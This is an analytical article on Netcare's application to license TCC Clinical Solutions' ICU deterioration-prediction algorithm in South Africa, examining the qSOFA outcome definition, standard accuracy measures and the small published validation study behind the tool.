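# Netcare's application to license an AI algorithm that predicts patient deterioration in South Africa

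## What Netcare announced, and the terms needed to follow it

In early August 2026, the South African private hospital group Netcare announced that it was applying to become the local distributor of an artificial intelligence (AI) algorithm that predicts whether an intensive care patient will deteriorate within about ten hours. The algorithm, made by the German company Telehealth Competence Centre (TCC) Clinical Solutions, bases its predictions on four vital signs (basic body measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure). Netcare is applying to the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA), the state regulator of medicines and medical devices. It wants to use the algorithm more widely in its hospitals, and it supports the application with a study it calls successful, conducted in its own intensive care and high care units.

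TechCentral's *Netcare bets on AI to catch deterioration doctors cannot see* (2026) appeared on 5 August, and ITWeb's *Netcare submits AI clinical algorithm for approval* (2026) on 6 August. The press release on Netcare's own site, *Partnership with German AI health developer expands* (2026), is dated 7 August. The accounts differ slightly on how far the application had got. ITWeb reported that Netcare had submitted it, while Netcare's release described the algorithm as "being submitted". Netcare gave no filing date. The description of the study as "successful" was, at that point, Netcare's own, and the company gave no number of patients, no count of missed cases or false alarms, and no comparison with units that worked without the algorithm.

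### The parties

Netcare is a large business by South African standards, with revenue of R26.3 billion in the year to 30 September 2025 and R13.3 billion in the following six months, according to its *Unaudited Interim Group Results* (2026). Hospitals and emergency services brought in almost 98% of the half-year revenue. The group also runs primary care clinics, an ambulance service, mental health hospitals and dialysis units, according to its *Results for the half year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). Its wind power plans cover 62 hospitals and clinics, which gives some idea of its spread. The patients the algorithm concerns are a growing part of Netcare's work. The company told shareholders that its cases were more complex than before the COVID-19 pandemic, and that it was filling more intensive care and high care beds than in 2019.

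The manufacturer is TCC Clinical Solutions (TCC). According to its staff page, *Who's doing the work?*, chief executive and co-founder Christian Storm worked for 15 years in intensive care at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. The managing director, Heiko Borwieck, spent 30 years as a manager in medical technology at Dräger and Philips. The page also lists seven doctors with intensive care experience, a head of AI and three data scientists. That is a reasonable mix of people for designing something that nurses and doctors can use, but only data can show whether its predictions are right.

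Netcare and TCC began their partnership in 2023. Netcare credits TCC's scientists with developing the algorithm. It says researchers from Netcare, TCC, the University of KwaZulu-Natal and DigitalOn Tech, a South African company, tested it over several years. The release contains no breakdown of who did what. Netcare and TCC both stand to gain if the tool spreads, and one public relations firm issued the release for both. The university has the least obvious commercial stake, so it would help to know how much of the analysis its researchers did.

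SAHPRA decides whether to grant the licence, which a company needs to distribute medical devices in South Africa. How much such a licence establishes about the device itself is a separate legal question.

### CareOn, the record system underneath

The algorithm monitors patients around the clock, so it needs a continuous supply of their vital signs in digital form. These arrive through CareOn, Netcare's electronic record system. Netcare finished introducing electronic records across all its operations in 2024, as part of a ten-year strategy launched in 2018. By the time of its 2026 interim results, the group was generating more than 53 gigabytes of clinical data a day.

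Netcare says that the system has paid for itself. It spent R670 million, made up of R320 million on equipment and other capital items and R350 million on putting the system in. It reports savings of R705 million since its 2022 financial year, only R35 million more than it spent, and the two figures are not fully comparable. The savings are gross and include "cost avoidance", an estimate of money that Netcare would otherwise have spent. The R670 million covers the project only up to its completion, and running costs since then are counted in the group's ordinary expenses. Netcare expects a yearly return above 30% in the long run. When it released its full-year results in November, it repeated that the system had paid for itself, and eNCA's *Netcare’s Tech investment pays off* (2026) reported that the group's digital projects had saved more than they cost.

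These figures cover the record system as a whole, so they are not evidence that the algorithm helps patients, but they do explain why Netcare is keen to build on the data it now has. They are also part of a strategy closely tied to the chief executive, Richard Friedland, who retires on 31 December 2026. Melanie Da Costa takes over the next day, and Friedland stays on as an adviser until the end of June 2027.

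In its interim results, Netcare told shareholders that it had already introduced an algorithm to predict sepsis in intensive care, and that the algorithm allowed earlier treatment and better outcomes. It did not name the maker or give figures. If this is TCC's algorithm, which seems likely, the application concerns expanding the use of a tool that some Netcare units were already using. The phrase "wider use" in the August release fits that reading.

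### Why patients deteriorate, and why hours count

An intensive care unit treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Many need a ventilator to breathe or a constant drip of drugs to maintain their blood pressure, and each nurse looks after only one or two patients. A high care unit, one level below, treats patients who need closer monitoring than a general ward can offer, but most of them can breathe without a ventilator. Patients move between the two units as they get better or worse.

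In both places, sensors stay attached to the patient. Electrodes on the chest pick up the heartbeat and often the breathing, a clip on the finger measures how much oxygen the blood carries, and a cuff or a thin tube in an artery measures blood pressure. On a general ward, a nurse may instead come round with a cuff every few hours. Continuous monitoring produces a curve, in which a slow drift is much easier to find than in a few separate readings.

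Deterioration means a life-threatening worsening of the patient's condition. The published study of TCC's algorithm uses a narrower definition, a score of 2 or more on a bedside scale called qSOFA. Deterioration has many causes. Reitze Rodseth, who heads clinical data innovation and research at Netcare, mentions heart failure, respiratory failure, infection, sepsis and sudden heart rhythm disturbances. Prediction is plausible because the body usually compensates first. When a patient loses blood or an infection widens the blood vessels, the heart speeds up and breathing quickens, which keeps blood pressure and oxygen supply close to normal for a while. When the body can no longer compensate, the pressure drops. In the hours before that, each measurement may look tolerable by itself even though the combination is already abnormal.

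The same pattern can appear in a patient who is in no danger, because pain, fever and fear also raise the heart rate. Treatment can hide the pattern. A ventilator may set the breathing rate, some heart drugs keep the pulse down, and a drip can hold the blood pressure steady in someone who is getting worse. Some emergencies, such as a clot that suddenly blocks an artery in the lung, may happen with little warning.

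A few hours of warning matter most in sepsis, which is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's own response to an infection. The response widens the blood vessels and makes them leak, so blood pressure falls and the kidneys, lungs and brain get too little oxygen. Doctors can treat the infection with antibiotics and the low pressure with fluids and drugs, but they cannot always restore an organ that has gone without oxygen for too long. The international Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines of 2021 therefore recommend giving antibiotics, ideally within one hour, if sepsis is probable, or if it is possible and the patient is in shock (dangerously low blood flow). If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they allow up to three hours to investigate. Ten hours of warning would be long compared with these limits.

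However, the warning would be that valuable only if someone could act on it. If it comes ten hours ahead, when the patient looks stable and has no sign of infection, the doctor may be able to do little except check again later.

### From four vital signs to a doctor's decision

Netcare names heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's oxygen-carrying capacity in use) and respiratory rate as the inputs. An artificial neural network turns them into an estimate of risk by passing them through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between the layers. A training program sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the network's output with what happened to past patients, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The network can therefore pick up combinations of inputs that no clinician has written down as a rule, but a doctor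 who sees a high estimate cannot easily find out what produced it.

ITWeb calls the tool clinical decision support, which means software that gives clinicians information for a decision they make themselves. Anchen Laubscher, Netcare's medical director, similarly describes its output as data points that support doctors' decisions. The algorithm does not treat patients, so even an accurate high estimate of risk helps only if a nurse or doctor notices it, takes it seriously, examines the patient, finds a cause and has a treatment for it. A general estimate of risk does not identify the cause, so clinicians have to start looking for it after the warning.

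The boldest claim in the release is that the algorithm predicts risk "before it becomes otherwise detectable". TechCentral's headline went a little further and referred to deterioration that doctors cannot see. Both claims deserve some caution, because any nurse can read the four numbers on the bedside monitor, and an experienced nurse often senses trouble from things no sensor records, such as skin colour or a change in how the patient talks. To show that the algorithm detects risk before the staff do, researchers would have to record when the staff first became concerned about each patient and compare that with the time of the first warning. Good predictions from vital signs are not enough to show this, because the staff may have been making the same predictions.

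### Four measures of accuracy

Studies of such algorithms report accuracy using several standard measures, and a tool can look excellent on one and poor on another. For example, suppose 100 patients are in intensive care, 10 of them later deteriorate, and the algorithm flags 26.

| | Deteriorate | Do not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
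| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is how often the algorithm flags a patient who goes on to deteriorate. Here it flags 8 out of 10, or 80%, and gives no warning for the other two. Specificity is how often it raises no flag for a patient who does not deteriorate, which here is 72 out of 90, also 80%.

A nurse who responds to a flag wants to know how likely it is that the patient is really in trouble. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who do deteriorate. In the example it is 8 out of 26, or 31%, so an algorithm that is "80% accurate" in both of the earlier senses is wrong more than two times out of three when it raises an alarm. This happens because the patients who stay well outnumber the others nine to one, so wrongly flagging a fifth of them produces 18 false alarms, compared with 8 correct ones.

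The positive predictive value therefore changes with the ward even if the algorithm stays the same. If sensitivity and specificity are both 80% and 40 of 100 patients on a unit deteriorate, the algorithm flags 32 of them along with 12 others, so 73% of its flags are right. On a ward where 5 of 100 deteriorate, it flags 4 of them and 19 others, so only 17% of its flags are right. In practice, sensitivity and specificity tend to shift too, because wards differ in the kind of patients they treat as well as in how many deteriorate. A figure from one hospital's sickest patients may be a poor guide to another setting.

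All these numbers also depend on the threshold someone chooses for how high the network's risk estimate must be to count as a flag. With a lower threshold, the algorithm in the example might catch 9 of the 10 patients but also flag 36 of the other 90. Sensitivity would rise to 90%, specificity would drop to 60%, and only one flag in five would be correct. The better threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a patient compared with making an unnecessary trip to the bedside, and on how many unnecessary trips it takes before staff respond more slowly.

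The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above a randomly chosen one who does not. In the example, the 10 patients who deteriorate and the 90 who do not form 900 such pairs. If the model gives the higher risk to the patient who deteriorates in 765 of them, the AUC is 765/900, or 0.85. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUC is useful for comparing models, and studies often report it first. But it does not measure how many alarms a nurse will get in a shift, and a model with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms where deterioration is rare.

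When a tool like this runs on real patients, it can produce a new estimate every few minutes, so researchers have to say whether they are counting patients or individual estimates. A small error rate for each estimate can add up to several false alarms per patient over a long stay. A flag also counts as a false alarm if it brings a doctor to the bedside in time and treatment prevents the deterioration, so effective responses by staff lower the algorithm's positive predictive value. Researchers can avoid this by running the algorithm silently, with its estimates hidden from staff, but then they can't learn whether the warnings change what happens to patients.

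## The qSOFA score and its limits, 2016 to 2026

All of these measures depend on what counts as deterioration. A neural network learns to predict the event its developers mark in past records, and for TCC's algorithm that event was a qSOFA score of 2 or more. If the score is a poor sign of danger in intensive care, an algorithm could predict it perfectly and still be a poor guide to which patients are in danger.

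### Three criteria and a threshold

qSOFA is short for quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment. A patient gets one point for breathing 22 or more times a minute, one for a systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure at each heartbeat) of 100 mmHg or less, and one for an altered mental state. Staff usually judge mental state on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 to 15 and adds up how well a patient opens the eyes, speaks and moves. Anything below 15 earns the point.

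Here is an invented patient with pneumonia in a high care unit, scored twice, ten hours apart.

| | 20:00 | Points | 06:00 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 24 | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| Systolic pressure, mmHg | 112 | 0 | 98 | 1 |
| Mental state | alert | 0 | alert | 0 |
| qSOFA | | 1 | | 2 |

This patient meets the definition of deterioration in TCC's study by 06:00. An algorithm that works as intended would have flagged the patient at about 20:00, when the score was still 1.

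Because the cut-offs are abrupt, a fall in systolic blood pressure from 101 to 100 mmHg adds a point, while a far more dangerous fall from 98 to 70 adds nothing. Oxygen saturation is not part of the score. Someone whose blood pressure always runs low and who is breathing fast because of pain can score 2 without being in danger. A score of 2 therefore overlaps only partly with life-threatening deterioration.

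### How the Sepsis-3 researchers derived the score

In 2016 an international task force published a new definition of sepsis, known as Sepsis-3, and needed a practical way to recognise the condition. The full SOFA score, an existing candidate, gives up to four points for each of six organ systems (lungs, circulation, brain, kidneys, liver and blood clotting), for a total of 0 to 24, but it needs blood tests. The task force also wanted something a doctor could work out at the bedside.

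In *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016) developed the qSOFA score using 1.3 million records from 12 hospitals in southwestern Pennsylvania. They selected the 148,907 cases where staff had suspected an infection, meaning they had both ordered antibiotics and sent blood or another body fluid for culture. They split these cases at random into two halves, one to build the score and one to check it. For each candidate measurement, they found the cut-off that best separated patients who died in hospital from those who survived. They then added measurements to a regression model one at a time, keeping only those that improved the prediction enough to justify a more complicated model.

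The final model kept three signs. An altered mental state multiplied the odds of death by 4.3, fast breathing by 3.2 and low blood pressure by 2.6. The researchers still gave each sign one point, because they preferred a simple score to a slightly more accurate one. Their model used a coma score of 13 or less, but any score below 15 worked about as well, and that became the usual cut-off.

They tested the result on the other half of the cases, separately for patients inside and outside intensive care. The AUCs below are for predicting death in hospital. The models also include the patient's age, sex, race and existing illnesses, so what each score adds is the difference between its AUC and the one in the top row.

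| | Outside intensive care | In intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Patient characteristics alone | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| With qSOFA | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| With full SOFA | 0.79 | 0.74 |

qSOFA, which uses three bedside observations, performed slightly better outside intensive care than the full SOFA score, which requires blood tests. In intensive care, qSOFA added 0.08 to the AUC and full SOFA added 0.16. The task force therefore recommended full SOFA for identifying sepsis, and qSOFA as a prompt to consider it in patients outside intensive care.

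TCC's use of the score therefore goes beyond what the Pennsylvania data supported. All the patients in that data had a suspected infection, whereas the algorithm is meant for any patient in the unit. The researchers also tested qSOFA as a predictor of death, while TCC treats a score of 2 as the bad event itself.

### Why it discriminates less well in intensive care

Treatment interferes with all three qSOFA criteria. Doctors usually sedate patients on ventilators, and a sedated patient with a tube in the throat cannot talk or follow instructions. That patient scores a point for altered mental state as long as the sedation lasts, whatever the condition of the brain. The ventilator may also be setting the breathing rate. A patient in shock gets no point for low blood pressure if a noradrenaline drip is keeping it above the cutoff.

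Seymour and colleagues thought that ventilation and blood-pressure drugs probably explained qSOFA's weaker result. Full SOFA accounts for these treatments better because it gives points for the dose of blood-pressure drugs and compares the oxygen in the blood with the oxygen supplied.

Another reason qSOFA predicts death poorly in intensive care is that nearly all patients there are very ill, and a score with only four possible values cannot separate them much. *Comparison of qSOFA score, SOFA score, and SIRS criteria* covers surgical patients in intensive and intermediate care. In 92.7% of the 1,734 cases with suspected infection, the qSOFA score was 2 or more. All 163 patients who died had reached that threshold, but so had almost everyone who survived, and the AUC for death was 0.59, against 0.73 for full SOFA. The review *Sepsis* reports a similar gap among some 180,000 patients in 182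 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand, with an AUC of 0.61 for qSOFA and 0.75 for full SOFA.

TCC's study, *Machine Learning Models for the Early Real-Time Prediction of Deterioration* (Thiele, Rodseth and colleagues, 2025), avoided part of the problem by including only patients whose score started below 2. But a sedated patient can start at 1, and is then counted as having deteriorated if a nurse turns the ventilator up from 20 breaths a minute to 22. An awake patient who is breathing fast can also reach 2 because doctors decide to sedate and ventilate them. The doctors usually have a good reason, so the label will often be right, but the algorithm is then partly learning to predict what doctors do.

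### Two cohorts from KwaZulu-Natal

Researchers have tested qSOFA on intensive care patients at two public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal, and the results point in different directions.

The intensive care unit at Edendale Hospital in Pietermaritzburg can hold nine patients and ventilate at most six. Researchers reviewed the records of adults admitted from 2014 to 2018 to test how well the qSOFA score at referral to the unit predicted death there. Among 1,162 patients with suspected infection, almost two-thirds scored 2 or 3. The score's AUC for death in the unit was only 0.60 for both medical and surgical patients. Adding age, sex and HIV status raised the AUC to 0.64 for medical patients and 0.69 for surgical patients.

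At Edendale, after adjustment for age, sex and HIV status, a score of 3 was associated with 2.6 times the odds of death among medical patients and 2.7 times among surgical patients, compared with a score of 0 or 1. A score of 2 was much less informative. The odds were 1.8 times as high for medical patients (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.8) and no higher for surgical patients. This raises doubts about TCC's definition, which sets its threshold at 2. Among patients at the same unit who had no infection, however, a score of 2 was associated with 3.3 times the odds of death. The threshold may be more informative in injured patients than in infected ones.

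The other cohort comes from Inkosi Albert Luthuli Central Hospital in Durban, where researchers reviewed 235 emergency admissions to intensive care from within the hospital between 2008 and 2017. All the patients had suspected or confirmed infection, and 44% died in the unit. In this cohort, death rates did differ on either side of the threshold. Of the patients who scored 1 before admission, 22.5% died in the unit, compared with 57.3% of those who scored 2. None of the 11 patients who scored 0 died there, while 11 of the 13 who scored 3 did. The groups differed in more than their scores, since most patients who scored below 2 had come straight from the operating theatre, and the researchers did not adjust the death rates for age or other illnesses.

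The Durban researchers also found no link between survival and how long patients had spent at a score of 2 or above before reaching intensive care, a median of 38 hours. This is slight evidence against the idea that noticing earlier that a patient has reached the threshold saves lives, but the study did not assess what treatment patients got while they waited, so I would not give it much weight.

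Neither cohort provides direct evidence on Netcare's question, because both used scores from before intensive care began and the patients were younger than those in TCC's study, with average ages in the forties rather than the sixties. The score's performance seems to depend more on the setting than on the continent. *Prognostic value of quickSOFA as a predictor of 28-day mortality* reported an AUC of 0.80 among 519 feverish patients from emergency departments in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, about the same as outside intensive care in Pennsylvania.

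### The guideline's advice, and the rival scores

In 2021 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommended against using qSOFA as the only screening tool for sepsis. Its main weakness is low sensitivity, which matters because a screening tool has to catch most of the people who are in danger. In the Pennsylvania data, 30% of the patients who died had scored below 2. *qSOFA is a Poor Predictor of Short-Term Mortality in All Patients*, a review covering about 410,000 patients, gives a median sensitivity of 52% and a median specificity of 81% for death in hospital, with wide variation between studies.

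The score also tends to rise late. *Quick Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment, Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome* (Churpek, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) compared qSOFA with several older scores in infected patients outside intensive care. These included the SIRS criteria, which count abnormalities in temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells. Before dying or moving to intensive care, patients typically met two SIRS criteria about 12 hours earlier than they reached a qSOFA score of 2.

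The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (March 2026), the current edition, keeps the advice but phrases it positively. It recommends NEWS, NEWS2, MEWS or SIRS over qSOFA as a single screening tool for acutely ill patients in hospital, based on moderate-certainty evidence. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* that "recommend" marks a strong recommendation, and NEJM Clinician gives qSOFA's lower sensitivity as the reason for it. The new edition also keeps the one-hour and three-hour limits for antibiotics and still calls for hospitals to screen high-risk patients, a policy since supported by SCREEN, a large trial of electronic alerts.

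NEWS, the National Early Warning Score, comes from Britain. It gives up to three points each for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness, plus two if the patient needs extra oxygen. NEWS2 is its 2017 revision. MEWS, the Modified Early Warning Score, is older and similar but leaves out the oxygen items. Because the points increase as a measurement gets further from normal, both scores can detect gradual changes that qSOFA's single cut-offs miss.

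If the invented patient's heart rate at 20:00 had been 104, the oxygen saturation 94% without extra oxygen, and the temperature 38.3°C, NEWS would have given two points for the breathing rate and one for each of these. The total would have been 5, the level at which British guidance calls for an urgent review, compared with a qSOFA score of 1. A nurse using NEWS on a paper chart would have had the same ten hours of warning for this patient.

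NEWS catches more sepsis cases than qSOFA but also raises more false alarms. Kiya and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive performance of clinical scores and survival outcomes in critically ill patients*, scored 285 adults on admission to intensive care at an Ethiopian hospital, about half of whom had sepsis. A NEWS of 5 or more identified 90% of the sepsis cases but had a specificity of only 37%. qSOFA had a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 59%, and MEWS had 64% and 63%. MEWS had the highest AUC on admission, at 0.67, but the differences between the scores were small enough to be chance. None of these tools is very good in intensive care, which is a fair argument for trying to build something better.

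### Does predicting the score early answer the objection?

Netcare makes its case for qSOFA in the algorithm's published study, which Reitze Rodseth and Richard Friedland co-wrote. Thiele and colleagues point out that most severity scores rely on laboratory tests or examinations that staff carry out once or twice a day, which is slow for patients whose condition can change within hours. qSOFA requires no laboratory tests, which is an advantage when training an algorithm to forecast ten hours ahead, because a daily blood test can show the day a patient got worse but not the hour.

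They also want to flag deterioration from any cause, so the guideline's advice on screening for sepsis does not strictly apply to them. The Edendale results in patients without infection partly support this position. But Netcare has told its shareholders about an algorithm that predicts sepsis, and if this is the same tool, the guideline is relevant.

The researchers reply to the guideline that a high qSOFA score may mean sepsis is already under way, which makes it even more useful to predict the rise well in advance. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that qSOFA is late, since a forecast ten hours ahead would recover most of the 12 hours by which qSOFA trailed SIRS in Churpek and colleagues' study. However, a hospital could also recover those hours by using SIRS or NEWS, but with more false alarms. The researchers compared five statistical models with one another but not with NEWS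 or MEWS, so their study does not show whether the algorithm beats NEWS when both raise the same number of alarms.

The reply is much weaker on sensitivity. Suppose that 100 infected patients die and, as in Pennsylvania, 70 of them reach a score of 2. An algorithm that predicted this threshold perfectly would find those 70, and one that caught 80% of them would find 56. The algorithm might also flag some of the other 30, because their heart rate or oxygen level may be drifting too, but a study that judged it against qSOFA would count those useful warnings as errors. In intensive care, the algorithm would probably miss a smaller share of deaths, because more of the patients who die there reach the threshold. But many survivors there reach it too, and predicting the score earlier doesn't change that.

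It is also unclear how much new information the forecast adds. Systolic pressure and breathing rate are two of the algorithm's four inputs and also two of the score's three components. A patient who already has one point and whose systolic pressure has fallen from 125 to 108 is an obvious candidate for a second, and a simple trend line might predict that nearly as well as a neural network.

The algorithm does not use mental state as an input, although it was the strongest of the three qSOFA criteria in the Pennsylvania data. Mental state enters the record only when someone examines the patient, and Thiele and colleagues say their prediction comes ten hours before "documentation in clinical records". If a patient becomes confused at two in the morning and a nurse notes it at six, the record shows the deterioration at six. Some of the ten hours could therefore be a delay in recording the change.

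## Building and testing the algorithm on Netcare records, 2019 to January 2025

Thiele and colleagues built the algorithm from records that Netcare's hospitals had already collected, and tested it on 73 patients. Their account, published in the *Journal of Clinical Medicine* on 8 January 2025, appears to be the most detailed public description of how the algorithm works.

### From 7,156 patients to 173

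In February 2023 the researchers extracted intensive care records for 2019 to 2022 from Netcare's new electronic system. They worked on an anonymised copy in R, a programming language for statistics. Netcare, the Charité and TCC Analytics (part of TCC in Hamburg) shared the cleaning and analysis.

Of the 7,156 patients screened, only 173 (2.4%) qualified. They had to be adults with a starting qSOFA score below 2, at least 24 hours of recorded vital signs, and clean, complete entries for all three parts of the score. Of these, 76 later reached a score of 2 or more and 97 did not. The two groups had similar average ages (64 and 62) and a similar mix of men and women, and about half of each group had a circulatory or respiratory diagnosis. Age, sex and type of diagnosis therefore would not have helped much in telling the groups apart.

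The paper's abstract mentions 7,156 screened patients and 28,348 measurements, but not that the measurements came from only 173 patients. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily think that the models learned from thousands of people. There were about 164 measurements per patient, but the researchers do not define a measurement. If it is a full set of readings, each patient had a set roughly every nine minutes; if each of seven vital signs counts separately, the sets were about an hour apart. Either way, many readings from one patient on one day resemble each other, so they are a poor substitute for data from more patients.

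### Smoothing, scaling and choosing the inputs

Bedside monitors produce many false readings, for example when a finger clip slips or a patient coughs. To remove them, the researchers slid a two-hour window along each patient's 24 hours of data and replaced the readings with the median, the middle value in the window. If the heart rates in a window are 88, 90, 180, 91 and 89, the median is 90, while the reading of 180 raises the average to 108. This method also removes real changes that last much less than an hour.

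Thiele and colleagues do not specify whether the window ended at the moment in question or was centred on it. A centred window would include readings from the following hour, which a bedside system could not have yet, so a ten-hour warning would really be a nine-hour one.

Next, they standardised each vital sign by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how spread out the values are. If the average breathing rate is 18 breaths a minute with a standard deviation of 4, a rate of 26 becomes +2. This puts measurements in millimetres of mercury, beats per minute and percentages on one scale.

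The researchers started with seven candidate inputs, all of which monitors record automatically: systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, heart rate and temperature. They found that only systolic pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and heart rate had a relevant effect on the predictions. Dropping two of the three pressures makes sense, because the three usually rise and fall together. Temperature is a more surprising omission, since fever is such a common sign of infection, and the researchers give no figures for how much each input contributed. (The list of abbreviations under their diagram of the final model includes diastolic pressure and omits breathing rate. This is probably a slip, as both their text and Netcare name breathing rate.)

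### How the network computes a risk

Günther and Fritsch (2010), in *neuralnet*, describe the software package that the researchers used for the neural network. With four inputs and one hidden layer, the network calculates

$$o(x) = f\left(w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j \, f\left(w_{0j} + \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_{ij}\, x_i\right)\right), \qquad f(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the patient's four standardised vital signs and $o(x)$ is the estimated risk. The hidden layer consists of $J$ units called neurons. Neuron $j$ multiplies each vital sign $x_i$ by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the results and adds a constant, $w_{0j}$. The logistic function $f$ then converts this sum to a number between 0 and 1, so that a sum of 0 becomes 0.5 and a large positive sum comes close to 1. The output neuron multiplies each hidden neuron's result by another weight, $w_j$, adds up the products and a constant,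 $w_0$, and applies $f$ again. By default, the package skips this final use of $f$, so the output can fall slightly below 0 or above 1. In the published test, an output above 0.335 counted as a flag.

This example uses invented weights and a single hidden neuron. A patient's breathing rate is 1.5 standard deviations above average, heart rate 1 above, systolic pressure 1 below and oxygen saturation 0.5 below. The weights are 0.8 for breathing, 0.5 for heart rate, −1 for pressure and −0.4 for oxygen, and the neuron's constant is 0. The weighted sum is 1.2 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.9, which the logistic function turns into 0.95. If the output neuron multiplies this by 3 and adds −2.5, the result is about 0.34, which the logistic function turns into a risk of 0.58, and the patient is flagged. For a patient whose vital signs are all exactly average, the same weights give a risk of 0.27 and no flag.

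During training, the program measures the error by adding up the squared differences between the network's outputs and what happened, with 1 for deterioration and 0 for none. For each weight, it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower this total error, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. Thiele and colleagues used a version called resilient backpropagation, in which each weight has its own step size. The step grows while the direction stays the same and shrinks when the direction flips, because a flip means the last step went too far. Training stops when no small change to any weight would change the error much, or after 100,000 steps.

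The researchers do not report $J$, the number of hidden neurons. The numerical settings and functions they do list for training the network match the defaults in RDocumentation's *Training of neural networks*, where the default for $J$ is 1. With one hidden neuron, the network's output would always rise, or always fall, as a single weighted sum of four numbers increased. The network would therefore rank patients by that sum, as a simple logistic regression does. It would need at least two hidden neurons to pick up combinations of vital signs that such a sum misses.

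The settings for one of the rival models, the support vector machine, also suggest that each model may have received only four numbers per prediction. They include a value of 1/4, which the model's software uses by default for four inputs. If the models did receive only four numbers, they had one smoothed value for each vital sign and no record of whether it was rising or falling. They could not have distinguished a systolic pressure that had been 110 all day from one that had fallen to 110 from 140. That would be a strange way to use continuous monitoring, because its main advantage is that it shows drift.

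### Five models on 73 patients

The researchers randomly assigned 100 patients to training and the other 73 to testing, and compared the network with four other models. Logistic regression adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Linear discriminant analysis also uses a weighted sum, but derives the weights from the average and spread of each group. A support vector machine places a boundary where the gap between the groups is widest, and this version allows the boundary to curve. The random forest combines the votes of 500 decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the training data.

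Thiele and colleagues report rates instead of counts, but readers can calculate the counts from them because the test group had 34 patients who deteriorated and 39 who did not.

| | AUC (95% interval) | Caught, of 34 | False alarms, of 39 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.814 (0.717–0.912) | 29 | 13 | 69% |
| Random forest | 0.781 (0.674–0.887) | 24 | 8 | 75% |
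| Support vector machine | 0.778 (0.670–0.886) | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.765 (0.652–0.877) | 25 | 10 | 71% |
| Logistic regression | 0.762 (0.650–0.875) | 25 | 10 | 71% |

The network has the highest AUC, but its lead is small. Pairing each of the 34 patients with each of the 39 gives 1,326 pairs, and the network ranked about 1,079 of them correctly, compared with about 1,010 for logistic regression. The intervals overlap almost completely. Because all five models were tested on the same patients, they should be compared by testing the differences between their AUCs, but the researchers do not report such a test. With so few patients, it probably would not have shown a clear difference between the models.

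The test does support the claim that the four vital signs carry some information about who will reach a score of 2, because all five models, including the simplest, did clearly better than guessing. An AUC around 0.8 is ordinary for this field. *MultiCardioNet* (Jandoubi and Akhloufi, 2026) cites a review of six studies in which statistical and machine learning models for hospital patients had an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for traditional point scores.

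The network had a sensitivity of 85%, the highest of the five, and a specificity of 67%, the lowest. Compared with the random forest, it caught five more patients and raised five more false alarms. Part of this difference comes from the network's lower cut-off, since it flagged anyone above 0.335 and the random forest flagged anyone above 0.435. The researchers do not explain how they chose the cut-offs. If they picked the values that worked best on the 73 test patients, all the sensitivities and specificities are somewhat too high.

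They call the network a "powerful screening tool" because it misses few patients, and they acknowledge that it may tend towards false alarms. At one point they argue that lower rates of false positives favour the network, but in their own results it had the most false positives of the five. They may have meant false negatives.

The main results could also be far from the true values by chance. The 95% intervals, calculated from the counts, run from about 70% to 94% for the network's sensitivity and from about 51% to 79% for its specificity. The network would miss about 30% of the cases it is meant to detect if its sensitivity were 70%, but only about 6% if it were 94%.

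### The same network where fewer patients deteriorate

The positive predictive value of 69% depends on the proportion of test patients who deteriorated, which was nearly half (34 out of 73). If only 10 out of 100 patients deteriorated and the network's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag, on average, 8.5 of those 10 and 30 of the other 90.

| | Neural network | Random forest |
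|---|---|---|
| Correct flags per 100 patients | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| False alarms per 100 patients | 30 | 18.5 |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 28% |

If 10 in 100 patients deteriorated, roughly four out of five of the network's flags would be false. The network would catch about 1.5 more patients than the random forest but raise 11.5 more false alarms, or almost eight for each extra patient caught. In the test, it raised one extra false alarm for each extra patient, a trade-off that would be much easier to justify to a busy nurse.

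A lower rate does make the absence of a flag more reassuring. In the test, 26 of the 31 unflagged patients (84%) stayed below a score of 2. In the example, about 60 of 61.5 (98%) would.

The paper doesn't make clear how often patients deteriorate in Netcare's units, because the researchers kept so few of the patients they screened. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), which covers 40,132 intensive care stays at the Charité, found sepsis in 10.3% of them. Reaching a qSOFA score of 2 for any reason is probably more common than sepsis. If 20% of patients deteriorated, the network's positive predictive value would be 39%. But a monitoring system makes predictions all day, and far fewer patients will deteriorate within ten hours of any given moment than at some point during their stay.

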